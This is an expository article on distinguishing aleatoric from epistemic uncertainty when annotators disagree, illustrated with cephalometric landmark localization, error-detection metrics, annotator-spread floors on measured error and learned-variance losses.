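# Separating Aleatoric from Epistemic Uncertainty When the Target Is Ambiguous

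## Ambiguous targets and the two kinds of uncertainty

An anatomical landmark is a named point on the body, such as the tip of the chin, that a clinician marks on a medical image. Orthodontists mark a dozen or more on a side-view X-ray of the head (a cephalogram) and use their positions to assess how well the teeth and jaws line up. Machine-learning models can place the same points automatically, but a clinician who relies on such a model also needs to know how far off each point may be. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to estimate this.

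The tip of the chin is hard to place exactly because it lies on a smooth curve. In *Modeling Annotation Uncertainty with Gaussian Heatmaps in Landmark Localization*, Thaler, Payer and colleagues (2021) collected eleven annotations of each of five landmarks on 100 cephalograms. The annotators found the edge of the chin correctly but disagreed about where along it the tip was, and their marks spread about two and a half times as far along the edge as across it. They agreed most closely on the tip of the incisor, which is a real corner.

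Even careful annotators can disagree, because "tip of the chin" does not specify a single pixel. An *ambiguous target* is a quantity for which competent annotators give different answers to the same input. If every qualified annotator marked the same X-ray, their answers would form the *label distribution*, written p*. For a landmark, p* has a mean m, which is the average position, and a covariance Σ, which describes how far the marks spread and in which direction. For the chin, Σ describes a long thin ellipse lying along the bone. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, p* is the share of annotators who would answer yes. A training set contains only a few draws from p* for each image, and often only one.

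Part of the spread is *inter-observer variability*, the difference between annotators. Another part is *intra-observer variability*, the slight difference between the points one annotator marks on the same X-ray at different times.

### Why more labels remove only one part

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a coin toss, even the best possible model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. This kind of uncertainty is *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" is also at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would show that it means "head". This kind of uncertainty is *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in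 which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from very little data.

With an ambiguous target, the randomness comes from the population of annotators rather than from a coin. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when p* is known exactly, and epistemic uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about p*. Total uncertainty is the two combined in the model's prediction. This classification is common. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists annotator disagreement alongside sensor noise as a form of data uncertainty, and *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues, 2025) attributes the aleatoric uncertainty of landmarks to annotation errors and to the ambiguity of the points themselves.

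The distinction matters to anyone collecting data, because more marks reduce the uncertainty about m but not the scatter among annotators. Suppose that annotators of one X-ray scatter along the edge of the chin with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, and that a researcher averages n independent marks. The standard error of that average is 1.5/√n mm, which falls to 0.3 mm with 25 marks. The 26th annotator's mark will still vary around m with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm. Independent variances add, so the variance of a prediction for the 26th mark is 2.25 + 0.09 = 2.34 mm², a standard deviation of 1.53 mm.

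| Marks collected | Uncertainty about the mean (mm) | Uncertainty about the next mark (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 1.50 |

Going from 25 marks to 2,500 takes 0.03 mm off the last column. The 0.09 in the sum was epistemic and is nearly gone. The 2.25 was aleatoric and has not moved. (The sum treats the 1.5 mm as known. In practice the researcher would have to estimate that too, and a real training set spreads its labels over many different chins, which makes the estimate harder.)

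Valdenegro-Toro makes the same point with a ruler. However many times you measure a table, each reading is as noisy as the first. People object that the average of the readings gets closer to the true length. Valdenegro-Toro grants that it may, under assumptions about how the errors behave, but averaging doesn't make the ruler more precise. In the chin example, averaging improves the estimate of m without changing Σ.

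Epistemic uncertainty has more than one cause. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the uncertainty that comes from a shortage of training data *approximation uncertainty*. They separate it from *model uncertainty*, the possibility that no model of the chosen type can represent the right answer. A better type of model might solve that problem, but more data would not. Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only while the image, the instructions to annotators and the rest of the set-up stay fixed, and some researchers think this condition makes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty much less meaningful.

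### Two formulas for the split

In practice nobody knows p*, so the usual formulas use the outputs of one or more models instead. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the two formulas that most later work uses, one for entropy and one for variance. Both start from a collection of models that fit the training data about equally well. The models differ in their internal parameters (weights), written w.

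Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: add up −p log₂ p over the possible answers. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The decomposition is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

If w were fixed, any uncertainty left in the prediction could not come from not knowing w, so the average of that uncertainty over the models counts as aleatoric. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the same justification. The remainder is the mutual information between the answer and w, which is how much an observer should expect to learn about which model is right by seeing the true answer. If all the models make the same prediction, seeing the answer does not help distinguish them, so the mutual information is zero.

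Two models and two possible answers, A and B, are enough to see it work.

| Probability of A from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total is always 1 bit. The total therefore can't distinguish the top row, where both models predict 50/50, from the bottom row, where each predicts a different answer with certainty. In the second row, the models favour opposite answers, but the epistemic score is only 0.03. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), describes this weakness of mutual information, which stays low when predictions differ but each is diffuse.

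For coordinates, variance is the handier measure, and the law of total variance does the splitting:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means.

If two landmark models each predict the position along the chin with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, and their means are 4 mm apart, the aleatoric term is 2.25 mm². The epistemic term is 4 mm², because each mean is 2 mm from the midpoint. The total is 6.25 mm², which is a standard deviation of 2.5 mm. The same equation holds in two dimensions, with covariance matrices in place of variances. The 25-mark example also followed this law, with 2.25 as the average variance and 0.09 as the variance of the mean.

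The two formulas can rank the same set of predictions differently. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), they roughly match when each model's prediction is close to a Gaussian (a bell curve) of about constant width, but differ when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails.

These formulas differ from the definitions. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty uses p*, the real spread of annotators' answers, while the formula averages the spread that the models predict. If both models give 50/50 on an image for which every annotator would answer A, the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. Jonkers and colleagues note more generally that an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty has its own epistemic uncertainty.

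### Heatmaps, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Most current landmark models output a *heatmap*, an image in which each pixel's brightness represents how likely the landmark is to lie there, rather than a pair of coordinates. Schöbs, Swift and Lu (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heatmap-based Landmark Localization*, describe the usual method. For each training image, the researcher draws a target heatmap, a round Gaussian blob of a chosen width centred on the annotated point. The network produces its own heatmap from the X-ray, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the two, pixel by pixel. For a new X-ray, the predicted landmark is the brightest pixel in the network's heatmap.

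Annotator disagreement affects such a heatmap even though every target is a round blob, because squared error is smallest when the output equals the average of the targets. If annotators mark similar chins in different places, the best possible output is the distribution of their labels, blurred by the width of the blob. For the chin, this is a streak along the edge.

The formulas need heatmaps from several sets of weights, and the most common way to get them is an *ensemble*. The researcher trains the same network from scratch several times, often five, with different random starting weights. The copies reach different solutions, which tend to agree where the training data settle the answer and can differ elsewhere. Schöbs and colleagues train five copies, take the brightest pixel from each, and use the average distance of the five points from their mean as the uncertainty score. This takes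 five times the computation of a single network.

*Monte Carlo dropout* requires less computation than an ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network repeatedly, getting a slightly different prediction each time. Thaler and colleagues used 20 runs. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because all the runs are variations on a single trained solution, whereas an ensemble contains several. Jonkers and colleagues add that it cannot account for a wrong choice of model type.

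What the score measures depends on how the heatmaps are combined. The scatter of their peaks is an epistemic measure, since it ignores how wide each heatmap is. Averaging the heatmaps and measuring the width of the result captures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Thaler and colleagues tried both approaches with dropout and noted that the scatter of the peaks underestimates the uncertainty when the peaks lie close together, as they can when annotators disagree about a landmark's position.

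### How researchers score error detection

*Error detection* means using an uncertainty score to pick out wrong predictions. A landmark prediction, for example, might count as wrong if it is more than 2 mm from the reference point. Several measures of error detection are in use. They can be compared on an invented example in which ten predictions are ranked from most to least uncertain, and only the first and fourth are wrong.

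The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, and the wrong one has the higher score in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

A *risk-coverage curve* is closer to how a clinic might use the score, keeping the model's most certain predictions and referring the rest to a person. Coverage is the fraction the clinic keeps, and risk is the error rate among those, as in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026). In the example, the risk is 20% at full coverage. It falls to 11% when the clinic refers the most uncertain case, rises to 14% as it refers two correct predictions, and reaches zero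 at 60% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random referral as the baseline, which here would leave the expected risk at 20% throughout. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better.

That area has the drawback of depending on the model's accuracy. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its curve is lower even if it is no better at spotting the errors it does make. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) therefore relies on AUROC instead. The area also penalizes a confident error very heavily, because at low coverage one error makes up a large share of the few predictions left. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives a case in which the area improves although both the AUROC and the accuracy get worse.

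The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) compares a score with the best and the worst that one could reasonably expect. In the version of *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), one hands the predictions, most uncertain first, to an oracle that corrects them, and plots the error rate that remains. A random order gives a straight line down to zero. A perfect order reaches zero as soon as the oracle has dealt with the last wrong prediction. Then

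PRR = (area between the random line and the score's curve) / (area between the random line and the perfect curve).

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that correct predictions tend to get higher uncertainty scores than incorrect ones. The example gives 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. When every prediction is either right or wrong, this version always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information beyond AUROC. It is more useful for graded errors, such as distances in millimetres, because AUROC needs a cut-off to divide them into right and wrong.

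Recent papers on language models use the same name for a different curve. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) and *ReDAct* (2026) drop the rejected predictions and track the average quality of the rest. *ReDAct* also stops at 50% rejection so that discarding most answers cannot inflate the result. PRR values from two papers are comparable only if both follow the same convention.

### One score, two causes

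None of these measures distinguishes between the possible causes of a high score. Suppose two X-rays each have a predicted standard deviation of 2.5 mm along the chin, for a total variance of 6.25 mm². On the first, five networks predict the same position and a wide spread, because annotators' marks vary that much. On the second, the jaw has an unusual shape and the networks put the point in different places. A radiologist may well correct a mistake on the second X-ray, but on the first would add one more mark about 2.5 mm from the average of all the others.

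Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a model has to give an answer and nobody can defer the case or collect more data. Jonkers and colleagues go further and argue that a clinician mainly wants to know how far the prediction may be from the truth, whatever the reason.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters when deciding where to spend effort. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three artificial problems in which a model selected new points to label over 150 rounds, using either total entropy or mutual information alone. Mutual information led to better final predictions on a curve whose noise varied from place to place (a test log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better) and on a simulated control task (1.18 against 0.57). On the third problem the results were about equal (−2.04 against −2.06) because the two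 scores rose and fell together. So the separation helps only where noise and lack of data occur in different places. These were also toy problems, with models well suited to them.

With real landmarks, it is not obvious which kind of uncertainty a given score measures. Schöbs and colleagues use the brightness of a heatmap's peak to measure epistemic uncertainty, with a fainter peak indicating more uncertainty. Thaler and colleagues fit an ellipse to the heatmap and use its size to measure aleatoric uncertainty, the spread among annotators. But for a Gaussian blob of fixed total brightness, the height of the peak is inversely proportional to the size of the ellipse, so the two groups are interpreting the same quantity as different kinds of uncertainty. When Jonkers and colleagues tabulated earlier work by the kind of uncertainty it captures, they marked both methods "not clear".

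## How far experts disagree about a landmark, and what then counts as an error

Researchers need many independent marks on the same image to measure how much annotators disagree and test whether the width of a heatmap reflects that disagreement. A public collection of cephalograms from a 2015 competition has 400 X-rays, each marked by one senior and one junior radiologist. Thaler and colleagues used a random sample of 100 of these X-rays, with added marks from nine people experienced in medical image analysis, for a total of eleven marks per landmark. They chose five of the 19 landmarks to cover a range of difficulty, so an average over those five may not hold for all 19.

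For each landmark on each image, they fitted a Gaussian to the eleven marks. Its long axis is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread, and its short axis is the standard deviation at right angles to that. They published the ratio and product of the two axes, averaged over the images, and the axes can be calculated from these (the long axis squared is the product times the ratio).

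| Landmark | Ratio | Product (mm²) | Long axis (mm) | Short axis (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, tip of the chin | 2.57 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| L2, on the lower jaw | 2.12 | 2.73 | 2.41 | 1.13 |
| L3, on a bone edge inside the skull | 1.52 | 2.34 | 1.89 | 1.24 |
| L4, tip of the incisor | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| L5, a distinct point in a low-contrast area | 1.46 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 0.88 |

The published table gives no unit, but only millimetres fit. The paper also lists a blob with a standard deviation of 3 heatmap pixels and gives its product as 0.66, whereas in heatmap pixels the product would be 9. If the unit were pixels of the original X-ray, which are about 0.1 mm wide, the heatmap would be almost four times as fine as the image it came from.

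Measured by the product of the ellipse axes, annotators' marks spread about ten times as widely on L2 as on the incisor. This is because a side view shows the left and right halves of the lower jaw on top of each other, and if they don't line up, the annotator has to estimate a point between two edges. L3 lies on an edge that is hard to recognise and becomes ambiguous when the head is tilted. L5 is anatomically clear but hard to see, so a better X-ray might bring its marks closer together, though it would not do so for the chin. The direction of the spread matters mainly for L1 and L2, whose ellipses have long axes at about 39° and −44° to the horizontal. The other three ellipses are closer to round, so their angles mean little.

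Only two of the eleven annotators were radiologists, so the label distribution mostly reflects image analysts' judgments. Part of the spread may also come from consistent offsets between annotators.

### What the spread does to a diagnosis

Orthodontists turn landmarks into angles and distances and compare these with cut-offs. The effect of a misplaced landmark depends on the geometry. Moving one end of a line sideways by 1 mm turns the line by about 3° if it is 20 mm long, but by only about 1° if it is 60 mm long.

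Thaler and colleagues estimated how uncertainty about landmarks affects the diagnoses derived from eight standard measurements. For each patient, they drew 10,000 sets of points from the distributions their model predicted, worked out the diagnosis from each set, and used the entropy of the results as the uncertainty of the diagnosis. The model was trained on the junior radiologist's marks, and its agreement with the junior's diagnoses fell as they included patients with more uncertain diagnoses. The senior radiologist's agreement with the junior also fell as these patients were included, even though the model wasn't trained on the senior's marks. This is good evidence that the model could identify patients on whom two people disagree. It doesn't show that those patients' landmarks were unusually ambiguous, because even a small spread in the predicted points gives a high entropy when a patient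 is close to a diagnostic cut-off.

Screening for hip dysplasia in infants uses an angle defined by four landmarks on an ultrasound scan, with 60° or more counted as normal. In *Confidence in Angle Predictions for Clinical Decision Support*, Clement, Willoughby and Voiculescu had ten clinicians, five of them consultants, mark the landmarks on 70 scans. The clinicians' pooled angle differed from a reference expert's by 5.58° on average, enough to move many borderline babies across the 60° cut-off. The paper's model differed from the same expert by only 3.76°.

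Clement and colleagues take this to mean that machines have already exceeded clinical precision. The comparison can't support that, because the model had trained on the reference expert's labels and the ten clinicians had not. Clement and colleagues themselves suggest that this probably explains the model's smaller difference. A more useful result is that the model and the pooled clinicians gave similar probabilities that a hip was normal (correlation 0.92), although the widths of their angle distributions correlated at only 0.53. The pooling drew each landmark separately, so it could combine one clinician's first point with another's second, and the resulting angles may vary more or less than real readings do.

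A landmark's ambiguity can also be used to excuse errors in locating it. *Automated Landmark Detection for Assessing Hip Conditions* (Di Via, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) locates four points on X-rays and MRI scans of adult hips. Clinicians find one of them hard to place: the lateral cam point, where the head of the thigh bone stops being round. The mean error there was 5.50 mm on X-rays, against 1.07 mm for the centre of the femoral head. Automated measurements of the angle that depends on the cam point agreed only moderately with the clinicians' measurements. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 on X-rays and 0.41 on MRI, compared with about 0.45 to 0.56 among clinicians.

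Di Via and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to the ambiguity of the point. But the median error on X-rays was 1.76 mm, so a few very large errors must account for much of the mean. Because each image has only one reference mark, it is impossible to tell whether those errors came from ambiguous hips or model failures. Even in the best runs, the model missed five of the eleven hips with this kind of impingement.

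### The floor under measured error

Most landmark papers measure error as the distance from a prediction to one person's mark. Annotator disagreement puts a floor under this number. Write ŷ for the prediction and y for the mark of a randomly chosen annotator. The gap between them is (ŷ − m) + (m − y). Squaring it gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the annotators' marks average to m. Therefore

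expected squared distance = ‖ŷ − m‖² + tr Σ,

where tr Σ, the trace of the covariance, is the sum of the two squared axes. For L2 it is 5.79 + 1.29 = 7.08 mm², and for L4 it is 0.29 + 0.23 = 0.52 mm². A perfect model, one that always predicts m, would still have these errors. The table gives their square roots, along with the figures for a model that is 1 mm away from m. The last column is the chance that a perfect prediction falls within 2 mm of a random annotator's mark, if the marks are Gaussian.

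| Landmark | tr Σ (mm²) | Perfect model (mm) | Model 1 mm off (mm) | Perfect model within 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 96% |
| L2 | 7.1 | 2.66 | 2.84 | 48% |
| L3 | 5.1 | 2.26 | 2.47 | 56% |
| L4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.23 | over 99.9% |
| L5 | 2.4 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 81% |

Predictions within two millimetres customarily count as successful, but even a perfect model would meet that limit only 76% of the time over these five landmarks. The lowest achievable error is, if anything, slightly higher than this estimate, because the published axes are averages over 100 images, and squaring an average gives less than averaging the squares.

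A model's error can fall below the floor set by disagreement among experts if the test marks come from one person whose habits the model has learned. Thaler and colleagues got 89.8% of predictions within 2 mm, over all 19 landmarks, when they trained and tested on the junior radiologist's marks alone. The floor for that test depends on how much the junior radiologist's own marks vary, which is probably less than the spread among all eleven annotators.

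A 1 mm mistake by the model raises the measured error by 70% on L4 but by only 7% on L2. On an ambiguous landmark, measured error therefore mostly reflects disagreement among annotators. This can make an uncertainty score look much better than it is. Suppose a perfect model marks L2 and L4 on many X-rays, and a prediction counts as wrong when it is more than 2 mm from one annotator's mark. About half the L2 predictions and almost none of the L4 predictions will count as wrong. A score that gives every L2 prediction the same high value and every L4 prediction the same low value will then have an AUROC of about 0.84, even though the model made no mistakes.

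### Which distance to measure

One remedy is to compare predictions with the average of a panel, which lowers the floor on the squared error from tr Σ to tr Σ/n for n independent annotators. Another is to measure the distance to the nearest annotator, on the grounds that any expert's answer is acceptable. The following figures are for L2, again as root-mean-square distances. The second column is for a model that is off by 2.4 mm (one standard deviation) along the long axis.

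| Reference | Perfect model (mm) | Model 2.4 mm off (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Average of 3 annotators | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Average of 11 annotators | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Nearest of 11 annotators | about 0.7 | about 0.9 |

The nearest annotator's mark is a poor reference for measuring error, because it hardly penalises a substantial mistake and penalises mistakes even less as the panel grows. The panel average is a much better reference, but it can mislead when annotators disagree. If half favour one spot and half another, the average lies between them, where nobody would put the landmark.

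A third option is to divide the distance by the annotators' spread, so that an error counts for more where people agree. Ideally the scaling would depend on direction. At the chin, a prediction 1 mm from the mean along the edge is about one standard deviation away, while a prediction 1 mm from the mean across the edge is 2.6 standard deviations away and probably off the bone.

All of these measures score a single point. One can also compare the model's whole predicted distribution with that of the annotators. By that standard, a model that puts the point exactly at m but reports half the real spread has made an error. In principle this error can reach zero, since a model that outputs p* would score perfectly, but the comparison requires many marks per image.

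The definition of error largely determines which uncertainty score performs best. If error is the distance to one annotator's landmark, the right score is total uncertainty, because annotator spread and the model's own mistakes both contribute to the error. Annotator spread contributes almost nothing when error is the distance to a large panel's average, so a good score then has to track the model's own mistakes.

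### Training on several people's marks

Researchers with several marks per image also have to choose what to train on. Salari, Rivaz and Xiao (2024), in *Reliability of deep learning models for anatomical landmark detection*, compared three options on the same 100 X-rays. They trained one network on the average of the eleven marks, and another on one annotator's mark drawn at random at each training step. For the third option, they trained eleven networks, one per annotator, and averaged their outputs. They measured the spread of predictions over 20 runs of Monte Carlo dropout for the first two options, and across the eleven networks for the third.

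| Training labels | Mean error (mm) | Within 2 mm | Correlation of model spread with annotator spread | Correlation of model spread with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all marks | 1.42 | 81.8% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| One mark at random | 1.05 | 89.8% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One network per annotator | 0.68 | 94.8% | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Salari and colleagues' conclusion that averaging the marks can harm a model is doubtful. They measured error against the average of the marks, so the first network came last even though it had trained on the same target it was scored against. Thaler and colleagues also trained on the averages, with a different network, and their errors on the five landmarks average 0.73 mm, about half of 1.42 mm. The first network's poor result probably has more to do with how it was trained than with the averaging. The third option also benefited from averaging eleven networks,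 and the experiment did not compare it with an ensemble of eleven trained on averaged marks.

Each of the eleven networks had learned a different person's marks, so much of their disagreement is the annotators' disagreement, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.82. Salari and colleagues treat the spread of the networks as epistemic uncertainty, as is usual for an ensemble. But the members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same labels, so the same formula would measure something else there.

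The least accurate model has the highest correlation with error, 0.93. Salari and colleagues suspect that this comes from using the averaged marks as the reference. A network that occasionally fails badly would also produce a high correlation, because its failures combine large errors with widely scattered predictions.

### Scoring against split votes

Disagreement over yes-or-no labels is usually settled by majority vote, so an image with six positive votes out of ten counts the same as one with ten. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, tested what happens if the votes stay split. In their "soft" AUROC, the image with six votes counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. When annotators disagree, even the best possible ranking scores below 1, a ceiling that corresponds to the floor for landmarks.

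They ran four image classifiers on nine tasks, covering skin lesions and chest X-rays, and the top-ranked classifier changed on several of them. On one chest X-ray task, detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung), the R² between ordinary and soft AUROC was only 0.465. Four classifiers are very few for a correlation, but the same thing happened when they fine-tuned the networks fully, and again with models from a public leaderboard. They also resampled the annotations and found that the soft measures gave more stable rankings.

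The soft AUROC still depends only on the order in which a model ranks the images. A model gets credit for ranking a ten-vote image above a six-vote one, even if it gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. This is a serious gap when separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because the probability itself is supposed to express how far annotators disagree.

### Tolerances set by the readers

Two papers from November 2026 on locating anatomical landmarks account for disagreement between annotators in their scoring. In *Beyond Segmentation*, Leccardi, Moglia and colleagues (2026) studied the two openings where the coronary arteries leave the aorta. Three annotators from a team of six marked both openings on each of 500 CT scans. Leccardi and colleagues measured the distance from each mark to the average position of the other two, and took the 75th percentile of these distances as the limit of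 ordinary human disagreement. This limit was 1.85 mm for the right opening and 2.59 mm for the left, where the boundary between aorta and artery is less sharp.

The limits would have been a third smaller if the average had included the annotator's own mark. With three annotators, the distance from one person's mark to the average of all three is exactly two thirds of its distance to the average of the other two, because the mark pulls the full average towards it.

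The two best models had median errors of 0.70 to 0.87 mm, while the annotators' median distances on the test scans were 1.48 mm (right) and 1.81 mm (left). Leccardi and colleagues do not claim that the models are better, because the models were trained to reproduce the annotators' average and the annotators were not. The error floor supports this caution. If annotators err independently with covariance Σ, an annotator's expected squared distance to the average of two others is 1.5 tr Σ, while a perfect model's to the average of three is tr Σ/3. A perfect model should therefore have about 47% of the annotators' typical distance, and the actual figures are 47% to 50%. So the models may be close to perfect, and this test set could hardly show any further improvement. It also would not reveal a habit shared by all the annotators, because both the models and the reference would contain it.

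Seibold, Havemann and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Landmark Detection in Chest Radiographs*, use a graded score in place of a limit. Two readers marked 50 chest X-rays, and the average of their marks is the reference. If D is the root-mean-square distance between the readers for a given landmark, scaled to the size of the structure, their formula gives a prediction with error e a similarity of

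exp(−e² / 2D²).

An error as large as the typical gap between the readers scores 0.61. On the skull X-rays, where D would be 3.8 mm for L2 and 1.0 mm for L4, an error of 2 mm would score 0.87 for L2 and 0.15 for L4. The tolerances in the chest X-rays vary nearly sixfold, from the dome of the left diaphragm to the top of the stomach. Each tolerance is the same in every direction, so a landmark like the chin would get too much tolerance across the edge and too little along it.

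By this measure, a model that predicts landmarks directly scored about the same as a human reader, with an average precision of 50.8 against 50.6 for one reader scored against the other. The mean errors were also close, at 14.2 and 13.6 pixels. But the model was scored against the average of the two readers, which is less noisy than a single reader. If the readers err independently, a perfect model should be about 6.8 pixels from that average, half the distance between the readers, so this model, unlike the coronary models, has plenty of room to improve.

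But the readers may not have been fully independent. Seibold and colleagues gave both the same starting points from a segmentation model, and the readers did not move about a quarter of them. This would make the readers seem to agree more than they do and make the tolerances too strict. The score also leaves out every landmark that either reader marked as not visible. The two disagreed about visibility 16% of the time, so some of the most ambiguous points are never evaluated.

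## The view that disagreement can be learned as noise

The most common way to handle an ambiguous landmark, such as the chin, is to treat annotators' disagreement as label noise and train a model to predict the amount of noise. This needs only one mark per image because the model can learn the spread from the hundreds of chins in the training set. If the model predicts the average position well, the size and direction of its errors will match the scatter among annotators.

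The statistics behind this are sound. If m(x) is the average mark on image x, the label variance is the expected value of (y − m(x))², and one mark y per image is enough to estimate it, provided similar images have similar label distributions. The model can therefore output an estimate of this variance, while an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout measures the model's uncertainty about m(x). But m(x) is unknown, so in practice deviations are measured from the network's prediction, which may be wrong.

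### A loss that fits the spread

Most current versions of the method go back to Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They assume that a label y follows a Gaussian whose mean f and variance σ² are both outputs of the network. Its density at y is

exp(−(y − f)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant gives the loss for one label:

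(y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ².

The first term falls as σ grows, so a large predicted spread excuses a large miss. The second term rises with σ, which stops the network from predicting a huge spread everywhere. For a miss of 3 mm the two terms balance like this:

| Predicted σ (mm) | Miss term | Spread term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
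| 6 | 0.13 | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

The loss is lowest when σ² = (y − f)², the squared prediction error, as setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows. For a group of images that the network cannot distinguish, the best σ² is the average squared error. The network can therefore learn σ² without labels for how ambiguous each image is.

The loss also changes how strongly each label affects the prediction. The effect is proportional to (y − f)/σ², so for the same error, a label with a predicted σ of 3 mm has a ninth of the effect of one with a σ of 1 mm. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation, and it gave them small gains in accuracy on most of their tasks. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with dropout, and they combined it with the aleatoric uncertainty using the law of total variance.

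Their best evidence comes from varying the amount of training data. The task was to estimate depth from a photograph, and a laser scanner supplied the true depths.

| Training set | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the data | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |

More data cut the epistemic estimate by almost two thirds and left the aleatoric estimate where it was, as expected from their definitions. When Kendall and Gal tested the full model on indoor photographs from a different collection, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed at 0.461.

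A stable estimate can still be wrong, and nobody knew the true amount of noise here. If the variances are in the same units as the errors, the full model predicted a total variance of about 3.3 while its mean squared error was 15, so the two estimates together left most of the error unaccounted for. Kendall and Gal also found that a model with only the aleatoric estimate and a model with only the epistemic estimate ranked pixels similarly. They suggest that each estimate compensates for the absence of the other where possible. This is useful for finding errors, but it suggests that an estimate may not measure only the kind of uncertainty it is named for.

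### What else the variance picks up

The loss depends on the size of the prediction errors, not their cause. If the prediction is off by a consistent amount b, the average squared error is the label variance plus b². *Position* (2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, points out that the learned variance then includes this systematic error and overstates the noise.

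Suppose annotators' marks scatter along the chin with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, and all five networks in an ensemble place the tip of an unusual jaw 2 mm too far along. The average squared error is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25 mm², so the networks learn a spread of 2.5 mm. Their predictions agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero. The 2 mm error is therefore counted as irreducible, although a better model could remove it. In response to this argument, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) concedes that a calibrated model cannot express such a bias in its epistemic estimate, but maintains that the estimate can still be trusted locally, if not everywhere.

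Overfitting has the opposite effect and makes the learned variance too small. A large network can memorise its training marks, so its errors on the training images fall almost to zero. The learned variance shrinks too, even though annotators disagree as much as before. This may be part of the reason Kendall and Gal's depth model underestimated its error. Testing on new images with one mark each would show that the total predicted variance is too small, but not how much of the shortfall comes from annotator disagreement.

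Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, demonstrate the problem on a simulated robot arm. The data contain no noise, because the settings of the arm's base and joints fully determine the position of its tip. They removed a range of one joint's angles from the training data, then trained each member of an ensemble to predict upper and lower limits for the output, a method related to training with the Gaussian loss. The ensemble assigned aleatoric uncertainty to the gap, although the only problem there was missing data. This uncertainty vanished after four rounds of filling the gap with new data.

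They also found leakage in the other direction, from noise into the epistemic estimate. On an artificial function with noise in two regions and missing data in two others, the epistemic estimate was high in all four. It was high in the noisy regions because each network had seen only a few of the noisy points and had fitted their noise differently.

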